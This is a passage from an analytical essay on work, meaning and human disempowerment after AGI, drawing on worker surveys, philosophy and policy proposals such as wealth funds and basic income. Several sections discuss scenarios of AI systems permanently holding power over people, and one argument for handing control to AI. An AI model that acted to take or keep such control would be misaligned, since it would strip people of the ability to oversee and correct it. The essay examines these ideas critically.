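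So people seem content to give up work in which nobody would miss them, but AI may not be best at those tasks. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apparently took the same 202 workers' ratings and compared them with a patent-based index of each task's exposure to AI. Workers associated the more exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and a sense of agency, and the less exposed ones with personal relationships and face-to-face contact.

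Language models extended the ratings to 10,131 tasks by imitating the workers' answers, but they agreed with people only moderately on some questions. The sample also leaves out most manual work. Exposure means that AI could do a task or greatly speed it up, so people may still do an exposed task and even enjoy it more. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that AI will take over the tedious tasks and leave people the interesting ones.

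### Who would leave for a guaranteed income

In June and July 2026, the polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, used their answers to sort 6,224 workers by what they valued most about their job. A third most valued its purpose, the chance to learn or the contribution to society, while 26 per cent most valued pay and benefits, 23 per cent the company of others and 17 per cent status. The proportions were similar at all income levels.

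The survey then offered workers a guaranteed income if they gave up their jobs, starting at 60 per cent of their salary and rising to 120 per cent. About three quarters said they would leave for their full salary or less. But 20 per cent of workers refused even 120 per cent of their salary. Refusals were more common among people who worked for a sense of purpose (23 per cent) than among those who worked for the money (14 per cent).

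People who cared most about status asked for the least money to leave their jobs. Their plans help explain why, since 55 per cent of them would start a business or look for other paid work. Most of those motivated by purpose would volunteer or care for someone, while 79 per cent of those who worked mainly for the money would rest, travel or enjoy their free time. Many people would therefore give up their jobs but expect to find status or usefulness elsewhere, which might be much harder after AGI.

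Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them asked for less money to leave. For each standard deviation increase in perceived threat, the amount fell by 2.1 percentage points of salary among people who worked for the money and by 3.4 points among those who worked for a sense of purpose. Gans's model predicts the larger fall in the second group, because people need less money to give up a job that has lost some of its meaning. But on a salary of $60,000, the difference between the two groups is only about $800 a year. People who worked for the money also asked for less, perhaps because anyone who expects to lose their job would be glad of a guarantee. Jacobs points out that pessimistic people may both fear AI and settle for less, in which case the fear wouldn't be the cause.

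All of these offers were hypothetical. The Indian sample was unusual because 77 per cent had a degree. Nearly 29 per cent of Indian workers refused every offer, compared with 16 to 18 per cent in the other countries. Jacobs works at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey, although his results aren't especially flattering to AI companies.

### What the feeling is evidence of

People who feel powerless when nobody needs their work might be noticing a real loss of bargaining power. If so, the feeling should be weaker in people with savings or a strong union, and it should appear as soon as an employer could replace the worker. In the invented example, the translator would be right to feel less in control after the demonstration. The hospital would keep £80 a day if it used the program, so it will never again pay her more than £120. She loses bargaining power at the same moment as her job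 loses some of its meaning.

The Mitsubishi interviews fit this reading, since financial security often protected people's sense of control. But savings also stop people worrying about bills, whether or not they add leverage. In Jacobs's British data, workers who expected AI to do more harm to their industry were more inclined to call the political system rigged, and this link was strongest among people who valued their jobs for more than the pay. These workers could be sensing a loss of political power, or could be angry about their jobs and blaming politicians. None of these studies measured leverage directly, so they can't show that people's sense of control depends on it.

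People might lose leverage without feeling the loss. Most of the chatbot users Beacock and colleagues followed felt more capable, even though the same technology could weaken their position as workers.

People may also feel powerless because they live in a society that respects work. In that case, retired people should feel much better than unemployed people, and unemployment should hurt less where it is common. The German retirement study supports the first prediction. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), by the economist Andrew Clark, supports the second. It found that unemployed people in Britain, particularly men, were less unhappy when more people around them were also out of work. One of the Mitsubishi workers said he was brought up to be a breadwinner and now felt "a bit inferior and insufficient".

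Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* cites eighteenth-century aristocrats, who didn't work for pay or regard work as a source of meaning. But they are weak evidence about people who aren't needed, because they owned the land everyone else needed and held many of the positions of power. Marienthal is a better test, and it counts against an explanation based only on norms. Nearly everybody there was out of work, so few could look down on their neighbours for being unemployed, yet people still became listless. However, they were also very poor, which people might not be after AGI.

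If norms about work are the main reason that not being needed feels like losing control, the feeling should fade as most people stop working. That would make life after AGI more pleasant, but it wouldn't show that people still had power. A generation that never expected its work to be needed might feel at ease even as its votes stopped having any effect.

People may also mind having the change forced on them more than the change itself. If so, those who choose to leave, or have years to prepare, should feel less powerless. That would explain why three quarters of the workers in Jacobs's survey would give up their jobs for full pay, while so many of the Mitsubishi workers were miserable. The canteen worker remembered colleagues who were furious because somebody had taken away their choice to work until they were 65. A plant operator who had heard rumours of closure for six or seven years was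 calmer, and thought there would be some relief in knowing. But choice isn't the only difference between the two groups, because people choosing a hypothetical income also know that they could look for another job later.

A reader of *What if people value their work mattering?* posed a thought experiment: if AI already solved all the problems in your field, would you want to ban it so that people would need you? One person who replied admitted that a ban would be hard to justify, since nobody in that world would have given decades to those problems expecting to solve them. This suggests part of the distress comes from broken expectations, which later generations wouldn't have. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, similarly writes of the challenges of "a transitional era". But another reader worried that their grandchildren would be born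 needing meaningful work in a world that had none left for them.

Shock can't be the whole explanation, because the Swedish participants with more than a year of unemployment were still more prone to low mood at 30. Some had been out of work for years, which should have been long enough to get over the shock.

The studies of job loss best support the importance of money, respect and choice. They provide much less evidence about leverage, mainly because nobody has measured it alongside people's feelings. Researchers could measure both by following workers in one occupation before and after a company demonstrates a machine that could replace them, and comparing those whose contracts protect their jobs and pay with those who lack such protection. If both groups came to feel equally powerless, the feeling would be a poor guide to how much leverage they had lost.

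## Whether irrelevance would be bad if people lived well

If AGI made later generations rich, secure and free to live as they like, and machines met every serious need, nothing important would depend on what people did. These generations might not miss being needed, because they would never have expected it. Philosophers disagree about whether they would have lost anything. Some think they would have lost their usefulness and others think they would have lost their power, and a remedy for one loss might not address the other.

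### Doing something that wouldn't happen anyway

Many people think that helping others is part of a good life as well as a way to earn money. If they are right, AGI might take something away even from people who have everything they want:

1. A life goes better if it includes meeting other people's serious needs.
2. Someone meets a need, in the sense that matters, only if it would otherwise have gone unmet.
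3. After AGI, machines would meet every serious need whether or not people helped.
4. So everyone's life would lack something that makes lives go better.

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman accepts the conclusion. He thinks that service, meaning work that meets others' significant needs and wants, is good in itself, but he doesn't think that being first to discover something is. If historians learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think less of Fleming's life, because his discovery was the one that saved people. By this reasoning, mathematicians could keep much of what makes mathematics worthwhile, such as the pleasure of understanding a proof, even if AI made every discovery first.

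The second premise is too strong. A lifeguard who pulls a child out of the sea has done something good even if a colleague was standing ready to do it. But if the colleague swims twice as fast, the lifeguard puts the child at risk by going in first. After AGI, AI would nearly always be more capable than people. People could still help where a slightly worse job does no harm, for example by cooking dinner for a friend, but they would have good reason to leave surgery to AI.

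Some pessimists think nothing could make up for irrelevance. In his 1844 notebooks, Karl Marx wrote that people fully realise their nature by producing what others need, which would be impossible in a world without needed work. Lederman replies that most work is bad, and that it would be a strange kind of narcissism to regret the end of disease because you can no longer be a hero. This seems right, since no decent oncologist would want cancer to continue so that she could treat it.

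She might still miss her work. Lederman compares this loss to the slow death of the dialects in his wife's Italian valley. People there have reason to grieve for the dialects, which have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts, but even the old don't want to go back fifty years, when food was less certain. He is more troubled that he wouldn't understand what AI systems were doing. He now feels part of humanity's effort to advance knowledge, although he works in a small corner of it, but he might feel no more part of the AI systems' effort than a cockroach feels part of ours.

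### Meaning without a job

In *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), the economist Daniel Susskind argues that the link between work and meaning depends on time and place. Ancient Thebes barred people from public office until they had kept out of trade for ten years, and Aristotle thought an artisan's life ignoble. Today, some people find meaning in their jobs, while others find it in hobbies, volunteering or caring for relatives. Susskind concludes that work can be enough to give a life meaning but isn't necessary for it. He adds that most findings about work and meaning come from societies organised around work, so they may not hold where most adults have no job. Daron Acemoglu, another economist, disagrees, arguing that people get their purpose from good jobs, which redistribution can't replace.

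Susskind has the better case about paid work. But the volunteer and the carer do things that somebody needs, and AGI could make their work unnecessary too. Thebes also needed the citizens who looked down on trade, because they governed the city and fought in its army. Although these examples are good evidence that people can live well without a wage, they are weak evidence that people can do so when nobody needs them.

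### Games and chosen difficulty

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a world in which machines provided everything, and argued that people would spend their lives playing games. He defined games as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she agrees to use a club because otherwise there would be no golf. The definition covers more than sport. Lederman includes the race to the South Pole, since nobody needed Roald Amundsen or Robert Falcon Scott to reach it.

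The Irish philosopher John Danaher thinks life without work could be an improvement. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, partly because they have to take orders, and that they could find skill, friendship and achievement in games instead. As Scripter notes, Danaher also worries that AI could cut people off from moral and intellectual achievements, such as curing malaria, even if they could still become brilliant at chess.

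Suits also saw a difficulty. Near the end of his book, the main character has a vision of people who discover that their carpentry and scientific research are only games, because machines could do both. They decide that such lives are hardly worth living, and persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones and that solved scientific problems need solving again.

It is hard to predict whether real people would react like this. Millions of people enjoy chess even though computers play it far better, but most of these players also have jobs or families that depend on them. Their enjoyment is therefore weak evidence that games alone could satisfy people.

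Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) extends the problem to leisure and family life, which machines could also make less purposeful. Nobody has to exercise if a drug can keep them fit. A robot could raise a child with unfailing patience, so a parent who insisted on doing it herself, and sometimes snapped, would be putting her own wishes before the child's interests. Lederman isn't sure Bostrom is right about parents, because many of the needs involved in caring for someone are small, and the value of helping each other might matter more than the fact that a robot would do it better.

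Bostrom thinks people would still have some purposes. They could set themselves goals that only their own effort can achieve, and they could keep up traditions that machines can't continue for them. For example, if a father's last wish is for his daughter to sing at his funeral, a machine can't fulfill it for her.

### Being needed by people who know you

Many people expect relationships like this one to give life its purpose after AGI. Clara Collier, writing in Asterisk, is afraid they are right. In her view, people can live meaningful lives without work but not without respect, and jobs let them earn respect for what they do, whereas without jobs respect would depend on who they were and whom they knew.

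Her examples aren't encouraging. At the court of Louis XIV, the duc de Saint-Simon spent much of his life on disputes such as whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes. In the early 1980s, the sociologist Susan Ostrander studied rich women in a Midwestern city who sat on charity boards. Several doubted that they had achieved much, and one said she was satisfied by "that illusion of being useful". In Boston's West End in the 1950s, working-class Italian Americans spent nearly every evening with relatives and old friends. They enjoyed one another's company, but they bullied boys who did too well at school.

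Collier chose these cases, and they have other explanations. Courtiers intrigued because the king could make or ruin them, not because they were idle. The West Enders were poor and had jobs, though not ones they cared about. Their case is still a useful warning, because they lost their homes when the city decided to demolish their neighbourhood. Although they relied on one another every day, they failed to organise against the demolition, partly because they distrusted anyone who tried to lead.

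### The generation in between

Scripter accepts that people could one day live meaningful lives without work, but he is concerned about those who have already built their lives around it. A lorry driver may have spent thirty years building an identity around life on the road. If self-driving lorries replace him, he could take up music, but he may lack the training and interest, which would take years to acquire. Other sources of meaning may exist, and may even be better, without being accessible to him. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem.

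Scripter calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning a "meaning whack", and the loss of a whole kind of activity a "meaning wipe". A driver whose employer goes bankrupt suffers a whack, but he can look for another employer. If the occupation disappears within two years, he suffers both. Scripter also cites the business scholars Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf, who point out that employers provide the organisation and equipment people need to contribute much to society, as a hospital does for an intensive care nurse.

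Scripter's argument is philosophical and doesn't measure how many people would suffer, and he accepts that some would adapt easily. But it explains how Susskind could be right about the long run and wrong about the next few decades. If Scripter is right, the speed of automation also matters. If lorries took fifty years to automate, most of today's drivers could retire as drivers, and few of their grandchildren would ever want the job. If it took five, many drivers would lose their jobs mid-career. This is a good reason to slow automation down, which Scripter is inclined to favour, but not to stop it for ever.

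### Losing the ability to steer

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity would lose an enormous amount of potential if people could no longer direct the economy towards ends they had chosen, even if nobody's quality of life fell. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This potential depends on which futures are still open to humanity, so we could lose it without anyone dying. One of Ord's examples is a world that nobody wants but nobody can change.

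On this view, how well humanity is doing depends partly on what it could still become. If people permanently lose control of their society, they can bring about very few of the futures they might have chosen. They may therefore have lost most of what they could have hoped for, even if everyone is still comfortable. The argument is much weaker if the loss is temporary, since people who regained control after fifty years would recover most of their options.

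*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* illustrates how much people could lose while still living well. Humanity could in principle settle about four billion galaxies, but AI systems that cared about people only slightly could keep them very comfortable on a tiny fraction of those resources and use the rest for themselves. People could never become as capable as the systems in charge. A commenter objected that this outcome is fragile, because AI systems that valued people a little less would let humanity die out, and systems that valued people a little more would give them some real power.

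It is hard to know how much distant galaxies should matter to us. Someone with a long and happy life ahead may not feel deprived without them. To count them as a loss, we have to care about what humanity might become as well as how people fare. But people who can't control what happens also lose smaller and more familiar futures. For example, a town that wanted to keep data centres away from its river could do so only if the machines agreed.

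### A kind master

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers got control, they might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, later said that we would want to be the family pet. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks that no amount of kindness would make this acceptable. He relies on Pettit's view that being free means having no master, even a gentle one. Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument roughly like this:

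1. Freedom is worth wanting.
2. Nobody is free while something dominates them, so we should want to live without being dominated.
3. A friendly superintelligent AI would dominate us, because it could interfere in our choices and we could not control it.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

Sparrow doesn't think it would be enough for the AI to ask us what we wanted. Governments consult their citizens too, but citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, and he doubts anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. He thinks people would be unfree as long as the AI could harm them, even if it never wanted to. They might also start trying to please it, as dogs try to please their owners.

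Luck tests the argument by replacing the AI with God. A perfectly good God could also interfere in our choices, and we couldn't prevent it, so by the same reasoning we shouldn't want God to exist. Anyone who hopes there is a God must therefore reject one of the premises. Some people would accept the conclusion instead. The writer Christopher Hitchens, for example, was glad to believe there was no God, and compared living under one to living in North Korea.

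Luck gives a better example, in which humanity grows rich and decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In one future, its AI can't act against human interests, and the aliens die or lose their freedom. In the other, the AI stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates us. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as possible, but not so much that nothing could stop us when we ought to be stopped.

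But the AI in this example protects others from us. Police officers also stop people from killing their neighbours, and republicans accept this as long as citizens can contest how the police behave. Luck can reply that contesting the AI's decisions would make things worse here, since nearly everyone wants the war. That is a much stronger reason to give an AI unchecked power to prevent atrocities than to give it unchecked power over how people live among themselves.

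Sparrow's objection would apply even if people were still useful. An AI that needed human workers could dominate them just as thoroughly, as slaveholders dominated people whose work they depended on.

### Handing decisions to better judges

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI. He compares leaving people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

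His view is easy to accept for particular decisions. If AI could allocate donated kidneys so that more patients lived, doctors who insisted on making the decisions themselves would be letting people die to protect their own role.

A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked whom a government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they served the state as an institution, officials would end up rubber-stamping the systems' decisions. If they served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and adjust the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

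His first question assumes that people can still change the AI's goals. If they can, they have delegated their decisions without giving up control, like the town that lets AI run its water supply but can still revise the system's objective. Few critics would object to that. The dispute is about giving up control permanently, and Davidson himself mentions a possible drawback of doing so. A good future might require people to work out together what they want. AI could simulate their discussion and carry out the result, but if it matters that real people take part, most of the value might be missing.

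### Peaceful decline

Some people would accept a permanent decline in human power if it happened peacefully. They compare humanity to the aristocracy, which lost much of its power as the economy industrialised. Few people regret this today, because many aristocrats went on living well and nearly all commoners gained. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, they could be in the commoners' position. People and AI systems could both gain from trade, and humanity could let them grow up and go their own way, as parents do with their children. From an impartial point of view, it is arbitrary to care only about biological minds.

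Much depends on whether AI systems can have lives that go well or badly. The commoners could enjoy better food and shorter hours, but if AI systems feel nothing, it is hard to see who would benefit from humanity's decline, even if the systems spread across many galaxies. Someone who thinks satisfying preferences is good in itself might disagree, but would have to explain why a preference matters if nobody would be disappointed when it went unmet.

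The comparison also overlooks that aristocrats who lost their privileges remained citizens, with a vote and the same courts as everyone else. People might not have equal standing with AI systems. If AI systems were better at investing, they would gradually acquire most of the capital, and people would have less and less to trade. Defenders of peaceful decline answer that the law could still protect people, just as it now protects each of us from everybody else, who could easily overpower us. But each of us lives among people who want the same protection and help to enforce it. Chimpanzees have no such arrangement with humans and had no way to make us accept one.

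A defender could consistently grant all of this and still say that AI systems would gain more than people would lose. But human decline would then be a sacrifice, and people would have good reason to want a say in whether to make it.

### The same life with and without a working vote

Two imaginary countries differ only in whether voting has any effect. In both, machines do all the work and treat people kindly, and always will. Everyone has the same large income, the same friends and the same hobbies. In the first country, residents could change any of this by majority vote, including the machines' goals, though they never do. In the second, the machines would ignore the vote. Nobody in either country has ever wondered whether the vote works, so life feels the same in both.

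Anyone who thinks that a good life includes meeting serious needs will find the same thing missing in both countries, because their residents are equally useless. The games are equally good in both, so Suits's and Danaher's arguments for games give no reason to prefer either. A utilitarian who cares only about how lives feel would also be indifferent. The first country is better by Sparrow's idea of freedom, and also by Ord's idea of potential, because it has more futures open to it. Davidson would have a reason to prefer the second only if voters in the first were likely to do something foolish.

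Most people would probably choose the first country, but perhaps only because they don't believe that the machines will always be kind. We could test this by asking how much income they would give up for a vote that worked if they were certain never to need it. Someone who would give up a twentieth of their income values the power for its own sake, while someone who would give up nothing wants it only as insurance. Nobody can be certain how machines will behave for ever, so the vote would be very valuable even if it were only insurance.

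People in both countries are equally useless, so if the second country is worse, uselessness can't be the reason. But people in the first country could change their situation. If they missed being needed, they could vote to keep machines out of schools or building sites and accept worse results. Suits's characters eventually do much the same. They outlaw the computers, and after enough time, everyone believes, by then correctly, that carpentry and science are necessary work.

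## Proposals for keeping human influence

Many people who write about AGI would reserve some work for humans, though few want to outlaw computers as Suits's characters do. Others would replace wages with a guaranteed income or part-ownership of the machines, or strengthen kinds of influence that don't depend on being useful.

New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol shows the difficulties on a small scale. Since 1949, the state has forbidden drivers to fill their own tanks, so stations have to employ attendants. The law has survived competition from other states because few people will drive far to avoid paying for an attendant. It gives attendants an income but little leverage, since the legislature could end a strike by letting drivers fill their own tanks. The law would also be easy to revoke. Oregon had a similar law for 72 years, then began letting drivers across the state serve themselves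 in 2023.

The same three questions apply to larger proposals: whether they can survive competition from those who don't adopt them, whether they give people leverage or only income, and whether those who no longer need people could take them away.

### Building AI that needs people

Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. They suggest dividing the abilities that make an AI system an independent agent among separate systems. One system might retrieve information and another might predict a plan's results, while a person sets the goal and decides what to do. They also want small businesses to be able to train AI on their own knowledge and keep that knowledge from the big AI companies. A plumber with twenty years of notes on a town's pipes could then sell advice based on them. If an AI company had the notes, it could sell that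 advice without him.

Drago and Laine hope that freely available models will push down the price of AI. They worry about an AI that can do most of a skilled job for about $20,000 a year. A company would save money by replacing an employee with it, but few employees could afford one to start their own business.

Drago and Laine founded Workshop Labs to pursue some of these ideas. Wiblin describes it as an attempt to let people create and own digital "clones" of their expertise. A tax adviser's clone could serve hundreds of clients while she slept, and she would collect the fees. But if one clone could serve a whole city, the city's other advisers would lose their clients. Drago and Laine accept that such tools could widen inequality. They reply that governments would still invest in people to find the few with outstanding talent. But a government could find those few with some scholarships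 and a good entrance exam, and neglect everyone else.

They don't expect this approach to last forever. They want to add some years to the period when AI depends on people, so that voters have time to react and more people can acquire a stake in the AI economy. Competition makes even this delay uncertain, because an employer can switch to full automation as soon as it becomes cheaper. The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores suggests the period could be short for work done on a computer.

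For the longer run, Drago and Laine imagine that everyone has an AI agent that knows their tastes and judgement in detail and earns money for them. The state would tax the person's income rather than the agent's activities, so it would still depend on taxpayers. This would give people leverage if an agent earned more because of what its owner knew. Otherwise, the state could tax the agents directly and leave out the owners.

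Giving everybody powerful AI also gives it to people who want to make a virus or attack a hospital's computers. Drago and Laine therefore put defences first, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to rewrite insecure software. They fear that after a catastrophe, governments would restrict AI to a small group.

### Decisions reserved for people

A law can make people necessary even when machines could do the job, just as election law makes voters necessary. When a facial recognition system identifies someone from a distance, the European Union's 2024 AI Act generally requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets, sitting on company boards or serving as senior executives. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 took a step in this direction by passing laws that deny legal personhood to AI.

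In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisions about government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They also recommend that organisations check whether they could still return decisions to people, which requires keeping staff who know how to make those decisions.

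People may sign whatever the machine recommends. An official approving 300 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people generally can't do the oversight these policies expect. He warned that a human signature could make a bad system look legitimate. The rule would still preserve some leverage, because officials could refuse to sign a plainly monstrous order even if they missed most ordinary errors.

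Workers can sometimes win such rules without a new law. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and the contract they ratified the next year restricts automation at their ports until 2030. They could get these terms because ships were waiting to unload. By the time the contract expires, the port companies may need dockworkers less.

### Taxes that favour human work

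Many governments tax people's work more heavily than the machines that compete with it. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at over 25 per cent, but equipment and software at about 5 per cent. So employers sometimes automate a job that a person could do at lower cost to society.

Suppose a clerk costs £100 a day in wages and £20 in payroll tax, and an AI system that does the same work costs £90. The employer will choose the AI. If the government moves the £20 tax from the clerk to the AI, the clerk costs £100 and the AI £110, so the clerk keeps her job. But if the price of the AI later falls to £10, the government would need a tax of more than £90, over nine times the price, to protect her job. Such taxes can correct a bias against workers and slow their replacement, but they become very expensive as AI gets cheaper.

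*Position* (2026), a paper on AI's economic risks, argues for a token tax, which charges for AI use by the amount of text processed. It says governments should pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after their citizens. The timing is sensible, but the tax would also make governments depend on AI for revenue, and the paper expects that dependence to weaken the incentive until it is lost. The money would protect citizens only if they kept control over how the government spent it.

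If only one country taxed AI, companies might also move abroad. To stop them from doing this to avoid ordinary corporate taxes, more than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum rate of 15 per cent for large multinationals, and dozens put it into law. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions. The 2021 agreement is a mildly encouraging sign that countries can cooperate on tax, but most of the leading AI companies are American, so a similar exemption from an AI tax would cover most of them.

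### Cash for everyone

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, proposes paying for one out of the wealth that AGI creates. Several large trials have tested something similar:

| Trial | Who was paid | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years | About six more days of work in a year |
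| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | 1,000 people on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | One to two hours less a week |
| Kenya, from 2018 | Adults in 44 villages | About $0.75 a day for twelve years | No overall fall after two years, but more self-employment |

The Finnish recipients were also more confident about their own future and their ability to influence society than people on ordinary unemployment benefits. Both groups received similar sums, so the difference may have come from removing the conditions attached to the money. But only 31 per cent of the recipients and 20 per cent of the comparison group answered the survey, and the happiest recipients may have been the most likely to respond.

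The American results are less encouraging. Recipients felt less stress in the first year, but this improvement had faded by the second. The money also had little effect on their political views or on how much they took part in politics. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped pay for the trial, which makes its modest results more credible.

These trials are good evidence that most people don't stop working when they receive a modest income. They are much weaker evidence about life after AGI, because the recipients could still look for jobs and lived among people who worked. The payments also had an end date, which may have affected what people did. In Kenya, people who expected twelve years of payments started more businesses than people who received the same monthly sum for two years.

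Ontario provides better evidence about whether such an income would be secure. In 2017 the province enrolled about 4,000 people in a planned three-year trial. The Conservatives said during the 2018 election campaign that they would let it finish, but cancelled it within weeks of winning. Some recipients had signed leases or started college courses because they trusted that the payments would last three years. They had votes and a good cause but were too few to have much political influence, while a payment to everybody would have far more defenders.

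Duvenaud expects a universal payment to cause a different kind of conflict, over shares of a fixed pot of money. He compares the people living on it to baby birds cheeping for food, because feeding one leaves less for the others. In his interview with Wiblin, he said groups might try to persuade the government that other people's ways of life deserved less support. Paying everyone the same amount would remove much of this conflict, but disabled people and parents have greater needs, so somebody would still have to decide who got more.

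### A share in the machines

People could receive part of the capital instead of an allowance. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes a bill that Bernie Sanders, a US senator, introduced in June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a national fund. According to McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026), the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5 per cent a year at first. That comes to $350 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 for each American.

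A thousand dollars a year wouldn't replace anyone's wage, though the amount could grow with the companies. Under the bill, an independent commission would manage the shares and could block company decisions that hurt the public. This provision may matter more than the payment, because it would give people some leverage as well as income, provided that voters had a real say in who sat on the commission. But the government would also have a reason to protect the companies' profits, even where that meant weaker safety rules.

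Investors might also wonder whether a one-time tax would happen only once, and start the next AI company elsewhere. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are too unlike the industries that usually pay for wealth funds. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that companies open to a public stake may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Congress does not appear to have passed Sanders's bill, and Cameron was still treating AI wealth funds as proposals in October 2026.

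OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, proposes a Public Wealth Fund that includes citizens "not invested in financial markets", as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The document also suggests higher taxes on top earners' capital gains and on companies' AI earnings, as The Decoder reports, and proposes that governments treat access to AI as being as basic as literacy. Welfare payments would rise automatically in a crisis, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Altman called the document a starting point.

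OpenAI can't enact any of these proposals, and supporting them commits it to little until a legislature votes on a bill. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced grants to 14 independent projects in August. Funding tests of these ideas is useful, but it doesn't transfer any shares to the public. A company could show it was serious by permanently giving up some of its own stock to a fund.

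A US law passed in July 2025 already spreads ownership, although Congress didn't design it for AGI. Under it, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If AGI multiplied the value twentyfold, a child would have $20,000, which would pay $1,000 a year at a 5 per cent return. The sum is small, but the account is in the child's name, so a future government would find it harder to take the money back than to end a benefit that needed renewing every year.

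One weakness of individual ownership is that people can sell their shares. In 1992, Russia gave each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers for very little because they needed cash and didn't know what the vouchers were worth, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A government could forbid people to sell their AI shares, but then they couldn't use them to raise money in an emergency.

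People could also own compute. Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a share of a future AI model's computing time, which they could use, sell or give away. California passed a law in 2025 to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, though it is meant mainly for research and innovation. If citizens owned half of a country's compute and companies had to rent it from them, the citizens would have real leverage because they could withhold something the economy needed. They would need something like a union to use that leverage, since one person withdrawing a few chips' worth of compute would have no noticeable effect. They would also need the police to stop anyone from seizing the data centres.

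### What happened to Alaska's dividend

Alaskans voted in 1976 to put part of the state's oil income into a permanent fund, and since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from it. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment, although more people worked part-time. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 per cent of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government.

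Then oil prices fell, and Alaska ran short of money. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. The next year the state's supreme court ruled the cut legal, because the constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising to restore the full payment and make up for the cuts, but legislators refused to pay for most of it. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, less than a third of what the formula in state law would have given.

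So the constitutional protection held, unlike the ordinary law. Voters also elected a governor who promised them the money and still didn't get it, which is worrying, though legislators could fairly say that the state needed it for schools and roads too. Alaskans had plenty of leverage throughout. People without jobs might find it harder to defend a dividend, but they would also care far more about one that paid for their food.

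Norway's fund has lasted without giving individuals a claim to its money. It holds about $2 trillion, over $350,000 for each Norwegian, and governments have mostly kept to a guideline of spending only its expected return. Voters benefit through public services and can dismiss a government that wastes the money, as they could before Norway had oil. The fund invests only abroad, and countries without AI companies of their own might be able to share in the profits the same way. But Norway paid for its shares with oil revenue, and a country that has lost its export industries to AI might have no money to buy them. Its people wouldn't receive Sanders's dividend either, since that would go only to people in the United States.

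Other resource funds have failed. Nauru, a Pacific island that grew rich on phosphate, had a trust worth over a billion Australian dollars around 1990 and lost nearly all of it through overspending and bad investments. In 2010, Iran began paying almost everyone a monthly sum to make up for higher energy prices. The government kept the payment but let inflation take away most of its value. People who depend on such a payment would need it to rise with prices, or better still with the whole economy.

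### Depending on a state that no longer depends on people

Kulveit and colleagues warn that relying on one institution to make up for another's failure puts a greater burden on the one that remains. If wages disappear and the state provides income instead, people need the state to treat them well just as it stops needing their work and taxes.

A household that earns $60,000 in wages and receives $5,000 in benefits would lose about 8 per cent of its income if the government stopped paying. After AGI, the same household might receive $80,000, all of it from the government. It would be richer, but a hostile minister could now cut off its entire income. The family might hesitate to join a protest, even if nobody had threatened it.

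One reply is that people defend the benefits they receive. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), the political scientist Paul Pierson showed that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both wanted to cut welfare deeply and mostly failed, largely because so many voters relied on it. Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security helped turn older Americans into one of the country's most politically active groups. A universal income could have the same effect on nearly everybody. This reply is strong as long as elections decide who governs, but it doesn't address the worry that they will stop doing so.

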